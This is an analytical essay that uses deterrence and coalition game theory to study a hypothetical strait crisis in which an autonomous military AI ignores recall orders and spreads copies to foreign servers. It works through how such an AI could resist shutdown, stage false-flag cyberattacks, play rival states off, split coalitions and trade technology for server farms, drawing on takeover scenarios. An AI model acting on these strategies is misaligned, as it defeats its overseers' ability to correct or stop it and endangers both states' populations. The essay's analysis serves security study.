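# Two rival states and an autonomous military AI: deterrence, side-switching and coalitions in a three-way contest

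## The three parties, their choices and what deterrence requires

A three-way contest between two rival states and an autonomous military AI is hypothetical. An autonomous military AI is an AI system with military capabilities that acts on its own goals and that its builders cannot reliably command. The home state is the state that built or fielded it, and the rival state is the home state's adversary. The subject draws on the study of deterrence, which developed around the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and on newer research into how people might lose control of advanced AI. Deterrence research is almost entirely about states, and mostly about two of them. Nobody appears to have published a model of exactly this three-way contest, so arguments about it borrow models that theorists built for other actors, and much of the difficulty is in working out which of those models apply.

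Jim Mitre (2025) raised this possibility with a US Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, was based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The fourth problem is "artificial entities", meaning AI with enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent actor on the world stage. Mitre says such entities might emerge, but he does not discuss how they would deal with governments. There are no reports of an AI bargaining with a state. The 2026 episodes in Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* are break-ins and probes.

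### A crisis in a strait

In a hypothetical crisis, two states dispute a strait. One of them, the home state, has given an AI command of its drones and patrol craft there, along with a set of cyber tools. The AI stops responding to recall orders. Its boats stay at sea, copies of it are running on servers in third countries, and the radar stations on the rival's shore have stopped working. The AI then tells both governments that it will leave shipping alone if neither state tries to shut it down.

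The rival state does not know whether its enemy ordered the attack on the radars. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI raised a smaller version of this worry in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), asking what would follow if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent hacked an American one.

Any of the three can attack. The home state can cut the power to its own data centres or sink its own boats. The rival can attack the AI, or use the confusion to attack the home state, and the AI can use its drones against either state. Any of them can also hold back, though waiting puts the states at a disadvantage if the AI is spreading to more servers by the day. They can also offer and accept deals. The home state might promise not to delete the AI if it returns the boats, while the rival might promise the AI computing power.

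A deal of that last kind is recruitment, in which one state offers its rival's AI resources, protection or freedom of action in return for help against that rival. An AI that accepts has switched sides. States can switch too, for instance by dropping an understanding with the AI when the other state offers a better deal. The two states can also form a common front, acting together to contain or disable the AI.

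### When an AI is a party and not a weapon

To be a party, an AI must have goals that differ from its builders', be able to act on them, and have something to gain or lose. A torpedo that circles back and hits the ship that fired it does its owner great harm, but it isn't a party, and nobody would try to negotiate with it.

The last condition matters most for deterrence. Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), separated brute force from coercion. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion works only on a victim that has something to lose, understands which behaviour will bring the harm, and believes it can escape the harm by complying. A driver who noses into an intersection threatens a collision that would damage both cars, and Schelling remarks that this will not work "against an unmanned vehicle". If the AI cannot be coerced either, then of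 the moves above, the two states can only destroy it or stay out of its way.

None of this requires the AI to have feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a common misconception that an AI with badly aligned values must be conscious to be a threat. Game theory does not require players to be conscious or sensible either. The political scientist Frank Zagare explains in *Game Theory* that a rational player is one that pursues goals it has set for itself, and that those goals may be quite unreasonable.

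There is serious doubt about whether an uncontrolled AI would meet the third condition. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour, and that a highly capable rogue AI probably would not share those incentives. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may lose their effect. This argument seems to conflate being hard to hurt with not weighing costs. Having copies everywhere makes an AI hard to hurt, which weakens threats against it, whereas no threat of any size would deter an AI that does not weigh costs at all. But an AI that secures its own electricity presumably has a use for it, and so has something to lose. To deter it, a state would still need to be able to put that at risk credibly.

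### Deterrence between two parties

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another party to leave things as they are. It is easiest to see without the AI. The rival state moves first and can either seize the strait or hold back. If it seizes the strait, the home state can fight or give way. This is the simplest deterrence game in Zagare's primer. The rankings of the outcomes, from 3 (best) to 1 (worst), are illustrative.

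Suppose the rival prefers an unopposed seizure of the strait (3) to the status quo (2), and the status quo to war (1). The home state considers war the worst outcome, worse than losing the strait. Backward induction solves the game by starting at the last move and working back to the first. At the last move, the home state gives way because it prefers that to fighting. The rival foresees this and sends its ships, since it prefers an unopposed seizure to the status quo. This holds even if the home state has publicly sworn to fight, because it would still rather break its oath than go to war.

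If one ranking changes, so that the home state would rather fight than lose the strait, the rival has to choose between war and the status quo, and it leaves the strait alone. The home state's threat is now credible, meaning that the home state would prefer to carry it out if challenged. The threat is also capable, meaning that it would hurt the rival enough to make the rival prefer the status quo. A threat can be credible without being capable. If the rival ranks even war above the status quo, it will seize the strait knowing that the home state will fight.

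In the first version of the game, the home state plans to fight if the rival does not hold back, and the rival plans to hold back. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium because neither state gains by changing its own plan alone. It lasts only because the rival never tests the home state's bluff. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every party would choose rationally at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The pair of plans fails this standard because the home state would not fight if the rival did not hold back.

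Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* concludes that a capable threat is necessary for deterrence but not sufficient, and that a credible threat is neither. Deterrence can work without a credible threat if the rival has one more move, so that after meeting resistance it can press on or back down. Suppose war is the worst outcome for both states, so the home state is not willing to fight one. The rival would still back down if it met resistance. The home state knows this and would resist, so the rival never starts.

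Zagare offers the theory for conflicts between states, groups and persons, but does not list machines. Extending it to an AI assumes that the AI ranks outcomes consistently and that the two states can estimate that ranking reasonably well. Schelling's point that a threat deters only if the target expects to be spared for complying also applies to an AI. If the states mean to delete the AI whatever it does, threatening deletion gives it no reason to leave the shipping alone.

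### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Arguments about whether the two states can cooperate often use two small games. In each game, the states choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the home state's ranking of the outcome and the second is the rival's, where 4 is best and 1 is worst.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of an arms race. Here each state decides whether to put more of its forces under autonomous control.

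| | Rival state refrains | Rival state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Home state arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The home state does better by arming whether the rival refrains (4 against 3) or arms (2 against 1). The same holds for the rival, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such games for testing AI models, includes a nearly identical one in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while the main rival faces the same choice. An enforceable treaty would solve the problem, but there is usually nobody to enforce one between states. Most of this literature therefore uses non-cooperative games, where players cannot bind themselves. Theorists who allow binding agreements study the core, the set of divisions that no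 group of parties could improve on by acting on its own.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Here, the stag stands for a joint operation by the two states to disable the AI.

| | Rival state joins in | Rival state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Home state joins in** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Home state stays out** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the first table is that 3 and 4 have traded places. Each state now likes joint action best and has no wish to cheat on a partner that turns up. But staying out is also an equilibrium, since a state that attacks the AI alone gets the worst result. What decides it is confidence. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and not just its rank, the home state should join when it thinks the rival more likely than not to do the same. Make the lone attack a catastrophe worth −5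 instead of 1, and it needs to be more than seven-eighths sure. (Both figures are illustrative.)

The distinction matters in practice because a prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement, while a stag hunt may need only reassurance. People and an AI could also be in a stag hunt with each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models human authorities that either trust an AI or strike it, and an AI that either cooperates or confronts them. The model has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. The outcome depends largely on whether the AI expects to do better by confronting people than by cooperating, and expecting an imminent strike can push it towards confrontation.

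### What a third party changes

With three parties, a threat against one changes what another can gain. If the home state sends its fleet after the AI, it has fewer ships to hold the strait, and the rival may stop believing the threat that used to keep it at home. A party that is losing can also look for a partner. If one state is trying to delete the AI, the AI can seek help from the other, and a home state that is losing to its own AI can ask its old enemy for help.

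Strength may even become a liability. Mel Deaile's *The Problem with Three* (2021), which is about the United States, Russia and China, uses the "truel", a three-way gunfight in which the worst shot fires first. He hits only a third of the time, and his best move is to fire into the air. The second-best shot will then aim at the best shot, who never misses and is the greater danger. If he hits, the weakest player gets the next turn against a single opponent. The truel assumes that each player wants the others dead, whereas deterrence is meant to prevent a fight, so the truel is more useful for understanding the dangers of a fight than for working out how to avoid one.

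A party that has not yet joined a dispute can decide its outcome. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) models one defender of the status quo and two challengers, the second of which acts only after the first has made a demand. Zagare had states in mind, such as Bismarck's Germany, which allied with Austria in 1879 to reduce the chance of a conflict with Russia. Here, the home state is the defender, the rival is the first challenger and the AI is the second. Suppose the rival is what Zagare calls cautious, meaning that if the home state resists its demand, the rival will press on only if it expects the AI to join in. Suppose also that the home state would rather give way than fight.

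Backward induction gives different results depending on what the AI will do, even though the two states' preferences stay the same. If the AI will stand aside, the rival would back down when resisted, so the home state would resist, and the rival makes no demand. If the AI will join the rival, the rival would press on when resisted, so the home state gives way to avoid fighting both, and the rival gets what it demanded. A home state that would rather fight both than give way would still deter this rival, which prefers the status quo to a war fought alongside the AI.

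A third party can also remove every deal that all sides prefer to war, as Gallop (2016) shows in *More dangerous than dyads*. In the standard bargaining model of war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have such a deal, because fighting does damage that a deal avoids. In an illustrative version of Gallop's model, the rules of the strait lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The home state wants 0, the rival wants 1, and the AI wants 0.5, which would leave neither state in charge. All three are equally strong, the winner of a war imposes its favourite rule, and each participant loses 0.1 by fighting.

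With only the two states, a war leaves each an average of 0.5 from the rule it wants, and the fighting itself adds 0.1, for a total loss of 0.6. Both states therefore prefer any rule between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. When the AI is added, the home state can fight the AI instead of the rival. Half the time the resulting rule is 0 and half the time it is 0.5, so the home state's average loss is 0.35, including the 0.1 from fighting. It will now refuse any rule above 0.35. By the same reasoning, the rival will refuse any rule below 0.65, so no rule is acceptable to both.

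That calculation assumes that the other state stays out of the war, but with these numbers it would join. If the home state attacks the AI, the rival expects to lose 0.75 by staying out and 0.6 by joining. Its entry raises the home state's expected loss to 0.6. A rule at 0.5 is then better for everyone, and the AI is safe because each state fears the other's entry. Gallop finds other cases in which this protection fails, and either two parties fight while the third stays out or all three fight.

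He also cites a dataset of military disputes between states, in which disputes with more than two participants had a 0.15 probability of becoming wars, compared with 0.02 for those with two. Some of that gap may exist because more serious disputes draw in more countries. His result also concerns policies that apply to everyone. When three parties are only dividing a good, a peaceful division is still possible, so it matters whether the AI wants a share of something, such as computing power, or wants the strait run a certain way.

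There are five main views of where a contest like this leads. The first is that the AI will gain by playing the states against each other, because each state wants it on its own side or fears it on the other's. The second is that one state will recruit the AI its rival built and use it to win the older quarrel. The third, contrary to both, is that the states will see the AI as the greater danger and unite against it. The fourth is that the three can deter one another, so that an uneasy peace lasts without any alliance. The fifth is that the three-way contest will never arise, or that one party will win it too quickly for the other two to manoeuvre.

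## The view that the AI gains by playing the states against each other

On this view, the AI's main advantage is the rivalry between the two states. Each state could use the AI's help and has to worry that the other will get it first, so both are willing to offer something in return, such as computing power, electricity or just a promise to leave its servers alone. The AI does not have to be stronger than either state to get these concessions, and it may even do better if it is weaker than both.

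### The third party who enjoys

The idea goes back at least to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote in the early 1900s. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, he calls such a party the *tertius gaudens*, the third who enjoys. In the simplest case, the third party does nothing to create its opportunity. Two enemies hold each other in check, which lets it take something that one of them would otherwise have kept from it. In the strait, for instance, the home state may not dare to send its fleet after the AI's boats while the rival's ships are waiting. A third party can also gain when one enemy helps it out of spite for the other. Simmel traces the English laws protecting workers partly to the Tories' rancour against liberal manufacturers.

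More often the third party trades its support for concessions. It needs only enough strength to let the side it joins win, which may be very little if the two main rivals are nearly equal. This is how minor parties in a parliament get large concessions.

A pivot is a party that gains because each of the other two wants it on its side or fears it on the other's. To be one, the AI also needs some believable way of dealing with both states. In the German parliament of Simmel's day, the Centre Party had few fixed commitments, so supporters and opponents of a wheat tariff both had reason to court it. Nobody courted the Social Democrats on that question, because their principles already obliged them to oppose the tariff. The AI in the strait may be closer to the Social Democrats. It has disobeyed the home state, which would probably like to delete it. If the rival concludes that the AI can never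 go back, it can get the AI's help while offering little in return.

The AI's threat to take sides also has to carry some weight. People in the sixteenth century described France and Spain as the scales of Europe and England as the holder of the balance. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), an earlier translation of his essay, Simmel warns that holding the balance works only for a considerable power, since a minor one that stands apart soon loses the others' respect. An AI that controlled only a few stolen patrol boats would probably be too weak.

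The third party can also start the quarrel. Simmel calls this *divide et impera*, or divide and rule, and gives an example from Venice. When the Venetian government wanted noblemen's estates on the mainland, it gave high titles to younger or lower-ranking nobles. Their elders and superiors took offence, the two groups brawled, and the government legally confiscated the estates of the guilty. Simmel thinks the technique works best when the third party keeps its distance and leaves the two sides to fight. An AI with cyber tools could try something similar by attacking the rival's radars and making the attack look like the home state's work. It could then demand concessions for staying neutral in a crisis it had caused.

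### Why the weakest party gets invited

In 1956 the American sociologist Theodore Caplow worked out which alliances should form among three parties of different strengths. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) lists his four assumptions. A stronger party can control a weaker one and will try to. Each party wants to control as many of the others as it can. A pair is as strong as its two members combined. Finally, a stronger party that tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance will provoke a better alliance against itself.

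Suppose the three parties have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, so that any two can beat the third. The strongest would join either of the others. The middle one does not want to join the strongest, which would control it, but has good reason to join the weakest, which it could control. The weakest would be the junior partner in either alliance and is willing to join either. Caplow therefore predicts that the weakest will ally with one of the other two, though he does not say which.

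W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested this in 1957 with groups of three male students who raced counters along a board. On each roll of a die, every player moved the number rolled multiplied by his own weight, so a player with a weight of 4 would always beat one with a weight of 3. Two players could agree to combine their weights and divide the prize. Cole's thesis *Uelative Conflict* (1970) gives the results for weights like those in Caplow's example. The two weaker players allied 59 times, the strongest and the weakest 20 times, and the two strongest 9 times. The weakest player belonged to 79 of the 88 alliances, and the strongest to 29.

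That looks promising for a weak AI, but it matters why the other players wanted the weakest one as a partner. Any two players could win together, so a strong partner was no more useful than a weak one. They may have preferred a weak partner because it would take a smaller share of the prize. If partners expect to split the prize in proportion to their strength, a player with a 3 gets three-fifths of it by joining a 2 but only three-sevenths by joining a 4.

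Cole tested this explanation in a game where players tried to eliminate one another. When the rules divided the prize in proportion to strength, the two weaker players made 107 of the 113 alliances. The two weaker players made only 75 of 145 alliances when the rules gave each partner half, and the two strongest players made 42. So the weakest player's appeal depends partly on accepting a small share. An AI that used its position to demand half of everything would lose some of that appeal.

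Cole also found that players tended not to ally at all if nothing forced their partners to honour the alliance, so the AI may struggle to find an ally if neither state can believe its promises. The results may also depend on who is playing. Vinacke and Gullickson, in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, ran a similar board game with young children and teenagers to see how strategy changes with age, and governments differ from college students much more than teenagers do.

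Caplow's reasoning has a further weakness when one of the parties is an AI. The middle party allies with the weakest because it expects to remain the senior partner. The rival state cannot count on remaining senior if the AI is copying itself onto more servers every week.

### What the weakest party's help is worth

An example shows how much bargaining power a weak AI could have. The home state has a strength of 45, the rival 40 and the AI 15, and any group with more than half of the total wins the whole prize, which is worth 1. No party can win alone, but any two can win together. The home state and the rival have a combined strength of 85, the home state and the AI 60, and the rival and the AI 55.

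The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed measuring a party's contribution by the average amount it adds when it joins a coalition, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. This average is the party's Shapley value. Here the first party to join adds nothing, because nobody can win alone. The second adds 1, because it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The third adds nothing, because the first two have already won. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The AI therefore has the same bargaining power as the home state, despite having only a third of its strength.

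This does not mean that the three will settle on equal shares. Call the shares *h*, *r* and *a*, for the home state, the rival and the AI. They add up to 1. A division is in the core only if no group could do better by acting on its own. Since any pair can win the whole prize, each pair would already have to hold all of it:

*h* + *r* ≥ 1, *h* + *a* ≥ 1, and *r* + *a* ≥ 1.

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(*h* + *r* + *a*) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5. Because they total only 1, no division meets all three conditions, and the core is empty.

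This means that somebody can always make a better offer. Suppose the rival and the AI agree to take 0.5 each. The home state, which has nothing, offers the AI 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Now the rival has nothing, so it offers the home state 0.5. The home state accepts, leaving the AI with nothing. The AI can always break up a deal between the states by offering one of them more, but either state can break up the AI's deal with the other in the same way. The AI's Shapley value of one third measures its bargaining power before anyone has made a deal, and the AI could still end up with nothing.

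If the strengths are instead 55 for the home state, 30 for the rival and 15 for the AI, the home state can win alone. In every order of arrival, the home state turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so its Shapley value is 1 and the other two have 0. The core is no longer empty and contains a single division, in which the home state takes everything. The AI still has a strength of 15, but its help is worth nothing because it cannot change who wins. That strength could cover the gap of 5 between the states in the first case, but not the gap of 25 in this one.

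The example treats war like a vote, which makes the AI's position look stronger than it is. A state on the losing side of a 55 to 45 split could still do terrible damage, particularly with nuclear weapons, so its opponents would not win everything. The strengths of two allies also may not simply add up. For example, the AI's drones might be of little use to the rival state if they depend on the home state's satellites.

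This view also leaves out what happens after a victory. If the rival and the AI destroy the home state, the AI is left alone with a rival more than twice its strength. An AI that looks one step ahead should therefore avoid destroying the home state, unless it expects to gain a lot of strength from the victory. It would do better to trade smaller services, such as intelligence or a promise to stay neutral, while both states survive.

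### The American pivot in the 1970s

The best-known historical case is the triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Lowell Dittmer's *The Strategic Triangle* (1981) analyses it in terms of which pairs were friendly and which were hostile. Dittmer calls the triangle a *ménage à trois* if all three pairs are friendly, and a stable marriage if two parties are friendly with each other and hostile to the third. In a romantic triangle, one party, the pivot, is on good terms with two others that are enemies. Dittmer considers the pivot's position the best, since both of the others have reason to keep it friendly.

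The United States was in a position to play the Soviet Union and China against each other for part of the 1970s. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and each government had grown more afraid of the other. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and Moscow that May, where he signed agreements limiting both sides' nuclear arsenals. China gained a counterweight to the Soviet army, and the Soviet government had reason to reach agreements with Washington before the Americans and Chinese grew any closer. By 1979, when the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations, they were starting to look more like partners against the Soviet Union.

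This supports the general idea that a third party can benefit from a feud without fighting in it, but it is weaker support for the idea that an AI could do so. The United States was the strongest of the three, or close to it, and was not asking either of the others to let it exist. The AI in the strait starts out hostile to the home state, so if it wins the rival's friendship, it becomes the junior partner in a marriage. It becomes a pivot only if it can also reach tolerable terms with the home state. Its offer to both governments to leave shipping alone if neither tries to shut it down could be an attempt to do that.

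### Splitting a common front

The greatest threat to the AI is the two states acting together. An attempt to split opponents or keep them from uniting is called a wedge strategy. Timothy Crawford's *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) argues that accommodating one opponent is more likely to work than confronting them all, since confrontation tends to push them together. Yasuhiro Izumikawa's *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013) argues that the choice between rewards and coercion depends largely on how much the divider has to offer. An AI with valuable technology would have a lot to offer.

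The AI can prevent a joint attack by promising a large enough reward to just one of the states. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a joint attack on the AI is worth 4 to each state, staying out while the other attacks is worth 3, both staying out is worth 2, and attacking alone is worth 1. Without a reward, the rival joins if it thinks the home state is more likely than not to join. If the AI promises the rival something worth 0.5 for staying out, the rival joins only if it is more than three-quarters sure that the home state will. If the reward is worth more than 1, the rival stays out however sure it is, and a home state that knows this stays out too.

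But the home state can also make an offer. A joint attack is worth 4 to it, compared with 2 if nobody attacks, so it could offer the rival up to 2 to join in. The AI would then have to offer more than 3 to beat that. (All these figures are illustrative.) The rival does very well because it is the pivotal player, with both of the others bidding for its support. The AI may survive, but it has to give something up for its safety instead of gaining from both states. In general, rewarding one opponent will split the coalition if the reward is worth more than that opponent would gain from joint action, and if the opponent's partners cannot or will not match the offer.

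### What an AI could offer

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, about how AI systems might take power. Shulman was describing many AI systems working together, with abilities far beyond any person's, so his argument applies less directly to a single military AI.

Shulman imagines AI systems that have escaped control but still depend on servers that people could destroy. Countries that are behind in AI may be willing to give a lot for the most advanced systems, which the escaped AIs can supply. He suggests that the AIs might approach North Korea, Russia or China if the United States and its allies were in the lead. The country would provide workers and infrastructure to build robots or server farms that the AIs controlled, and in return it would get technology to help it catch up. Shulman accepts that neither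 side would fully trust the other. But some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, and the AIs could point out that if this government refuses, another may accept. They could also threaten an attack and offer to spare a country that cooperates.

Patel asks what government "would be stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hopes that even China or Russia would refuse. Shulman replies that one might hope so, but the AIs would have many arguments. They could say that they were not hostile to humanity, that they had never agreed to obey the governments they were created under, and that whoever dealt with them would get better treatment later.

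A government could accept for rational reasons. The AI can sell technology to both states, unlike a promise to fight on one side. If neither state buys, the balance between them stays as it was. If only one buys, it gets ahead. If both buy, they are level again, but the AI now has server farms in two countries. As long as each state fears falling behind more than it fears what the AI will do with those servers, buying is the better choice whatever the other does. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and the AI gains without choosing a side. This is probably the strongest argument for the view.

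Shulman compares the AI to the Spanish conquistadors, an analogy he takes from an OpenAI employee. The small Spanish forces had better weapons and could win local battles, but alone they would have lost to the far more numerous Aztecs. Groups that already resented the empire rallied to the Spanish and made up most of the army that overthrew it. Afterwards these allies also fell under Spanish rule. The comparison shows that an outsider with better technology can exploit a feud it did not start. But the Aztecs' enemies may have had little warning of how the alliance would end, whereas any government that an AI approached today would know what happened to them.

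Shulman also considers whether governments could coordinate before this point. He says the major powers obviously share an interest in not letting AI overthrow them all, but they might fail to act on it if they cannot credibly assure each other that they are not racing for an advantage. Patel asks whether AI could help them check one another's intentions. Shulman thinks it could in several ways, but in his scenario the AI systems they would rely on are already working against them.

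### When the states fear the AI more than they want it

The main objection to this view is that the AI gains only while both states want its help more than they fear it. Simmel notes that the third party's advantage generally disappears once the other two unite. Shoppers can play competing producers off against one another, but not if the producers combine, because the shoppers then have no one else to buy from.

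This becomes more likely as the AI grows stronger. Suppose the AI in the worked example grows to a strength of 45, compared with 30 for the home state and 25 for the rival. Any pair can still beat the third party, so each Shapley value is still one third. But the AI is now the strongest of the three, and in Vinacke and Arkoff's experiment the most common alliance by far was the two weaker players against the strongest. By Caplow's reasoning, both of the other parties now want the rival as an ally. If the AI grows past 50, it can win without either state. It therefore gains most from being courted while it is strong enough to cover the gap between the states but still weaker than either of them.

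Supporters of the view can reply that a state may make concessions even to an AI it fears. The home state has a reason to do so if it would be worse off with the AI working for the rival, and the rival may have the same reason. Both states might be safer if neither dealt with the AI, but each might still make concessions because it expects the other to.

The states could prevent this while remaining hostile. Simmel describes English trades that fought over which of them should do a particular job, while employers threatened to give each trade's work to another. The proposed solution was for unions and employers to agree on a standard wage for each job, after which employers could choose whichever trade they liked. The trades would remain separate, but employers would gain nothing by playing them against each other. Two hostile states could similarly agree that neither will give the AI computing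 power in return for help, or that neither will keep any territory won with its help. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, and secret deals over computing power might be hard to detect.

Successful bargaining could also end the AI's position as a pivot. If it asks for server farms and drones, every deal makes it stronger and gives the states more reason to unite against it. It might keep its position longer by asking for something that doesn't add to its strength, such as a promise to leave its existing servers alone. But it would then be relying on two governments that both had reasons to break their word.

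## The view that one state will recruit its rival's AI

On this view, a state that gets the chance to turn its enemy's AI against that enemy will take it, because each state cares more about their rivalry than about the danger from the AI. If the rival makes a good enough offer, the AI may soon stop bargaining with both governments and fight for the rival. The obvious worry is that an AI that has already disobeyed the government that built it may also disobey the one that recruits it.

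### What the rival would gain

The first attraction is force, which counts twice when it comes from the enemy. With the earlier strengths of 45 for the home state, 40 for the rival and 15 for the AI, the home state led by 60 to 40 before the AI broke away and still leads by 45 to 40 afterwards. If the rival then recruits the AI, it leads by 55 to 45. (These figures are illustrative.)

The AI also commanded the home state's drones and patrol craft, so it probably knows where they refuel, what their sensors miss and how the fleet would respond to an attack. Some of this knowledge would stay useful even if the home state changed its codes, which it can do in a day, because it can't move its harbours. The rival can also check some of what the AI knows before trading for much more, which is much harder to do with a promise to fight. For instance, it can compare the AI's account of a radar's blind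 spots with what its own pilots have seen.

The third attraction is deniability. If the AI sinks a ship, the rival can point out that the home state built the AI and lost control of it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says an autonomous system could attack without orders if it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control. The country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order. A state that had secretly recruited the AI would benefit from that confusion. Its denials would become less believable, though, if the AI kept attacking only one side while running on the other side's electricity. The home state might also retaliate without waiting for proof.

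### An exercise with a Chinese AI

A 2025 RAND exercise called Cyber Surprise offers some evidence of how officials might react to a rival's AI. Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the American cabinet members who advise the president in an emergency. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the exercise, describes six sessions. The scenario begins when American intelligence learns that China has an AI called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. The Americans begin to lose their long-standing secret access to Chinese networks as the AI fixes security flaws. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but does not show whether its government ordered the attacks, an AI escaped its operators' control, or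 somebody else was exploiting the confusion.

Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of acquiring the model through intelligence operations. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. They were willing to take these risks even though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

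Acquiring a model is closer to theft than to recruitment. Nobody in the newsletter's account proposes making the AI an offer, and an obedient stolen copy would just be a weapon. But if LING MAO had escaped its operators' control, a stolen copy might not obey the Americans either, and they would then have to bargain with it or shut it down. The exercise is therefore modest evidence for this view. It shows that experienced people consider taking a rival's AI when they feel they are running out of time, though sabotage seems to have been at least as popular. The players were also all on the American side and faced no real consequences for their choices.

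Cyber Surprise is one of five scenarios in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe another exercise, Robot Insurgency, in an earlier report of the same name.

### What happens to states that sponsor rebels

States have faced a similar temptation with rebels. Many governments have tried to hurt a rival by sending money and weapons to people already fighting it. In a 2001 study for RAND, Daniel Byman and colleagues looked at 74 insurgencies active after the Cold War and judged that state support had played a major role in 44.

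Idean Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010) treats sponsoring rebels as a substitute for fighting a war directly. The sponsor avoids some of the losses of war but gives up some control over policy, because the rebels decide what to do with the weapons. It may know little about the group it chooses, and it cannot watch everything the group does afterwards. In a 2011 article, Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham found that outside support was more likely when the government had a rival abroad and when the rebels were moderately strong. Very weak rebels are unlikely to achieve much, even with support, and very strong ones have less need of a sponsor and less reason to accept its conditions. If the same holds for an AI, the rival is most likely to recruit it when it is strong enough to be useful but still needs help.

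Rebels also choose their sponsors. Belgin San-Akca's *States in Disguise* (2016) distinguishes states that deliberately support a rebel group from states where a group finds money or shelter that the government did not mean to provide. An AI could easily find such unintended support by renting servers in the rival state under a false name. The rival might then look like a sponsor before it had made any offer, and if it expected to be blamed anyway, it might decide to benefit by backing the AI.

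India's experience in Sri Lanka shows how badly sponsorship can go. In the 1980s India trained and armed several Tamil groups that were fighting the Sri Lankan government, including the Tamil Tigers. Backing several groups made India less dependent on any one of them, but the Tigers destroyed or drove out most of the others. In 1987 India sent troops to enforce a peace agreement. The Tigers refused to disarm and were soon at war with the Indian troops, more than 1,000 of whom died. President Premadasa of Sri Lanka, who wanted the Indians out, then secretly gave the Tigers weapons to use against them. The Tigers killed the former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991 and Premadasa in 1993.

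One case is little evidence of how often sponsors fail, and many have got what they wanted. It does show that a common enemy may keep a sponsor and its client allied only while that enemy remains, and that the home state can compete for the loyalty of its own rebels. In the strait, the home state could try to win back its AI by offering it an amnesty.

### Punishing the patron

The home state can also threaten the rival to make it give up the AI. Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman call this kind of pressure triadic coercion, and study cases where Israel punished neighbouring states to make them stop armed groups from attacking it. They argue in *Triadic Deterrence* (2012) that success depends most on how firmly the punished government controls its own country, and less on how its army compares with the attacker's. A strong regime can restrain the group and has a lot to lose if it doesn't. A weak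 regime may be unable to, or may fear that its own people would turn on it for giving in to an enemy, so punishing it can make matters worse. Israeli reprisals did not stop raids from Syria under the unstable governments of the 1960s. Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970 and built a much firmer regime, kept the border quiet from 1974, though he continued to support groups that fought Israel from Lebanon.

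A strong regime in the rival state helps the home state only if that regime can stop the AI it sponsors. A rival strong enough to contest the strait probably has a strong regime, but even a government with police in every town, which can close a training camp, may be unable to recall an AI that has copies in five other countries. Almost any state could turn out to be weak in this respect. The home state would then be punishing the rival for something the rival could no longer prevent.

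Going after the patron may also look weak. Lieberman points out in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion* that a state that pressures a third party reveals that it lacks enough leverage over its real target. A weaker side can use third parties too. Lieberman's example is the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran, in which Iran reportedly threatened Gulf states and shipping to limit what the Americans and Israelis would do to it. A recruited AI could do the same by threatening the ports of the home state's allies whenever the home state prepared to punish the rival. The threat loses most of its value if the home state decides that the strait is worth the damage to its allies.

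### Where an AI differs from a rebel army

The comparison with rebels probably makes recruitment look safer than it is. Rebels usually want something in the country they are fighting, such as independence or power in the capital. The Tamil Tigers could kill an Indian politician, but they couldn't take over India and had no wish to. An AI may have no attachment to its home state, and if it wants computing power, its patron has plenty that it could try to seize.

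Rebels also grow slowly because they have to find and train people, whereas an AI that can copy itself grows as fast as it gets hardware. Its patron may be providing that hardware, which gives the patron unusual leverage until the AI has enough servers elsewhere. The patron can cut the power to a server hall more easily than it can disarm a guerrilla army.

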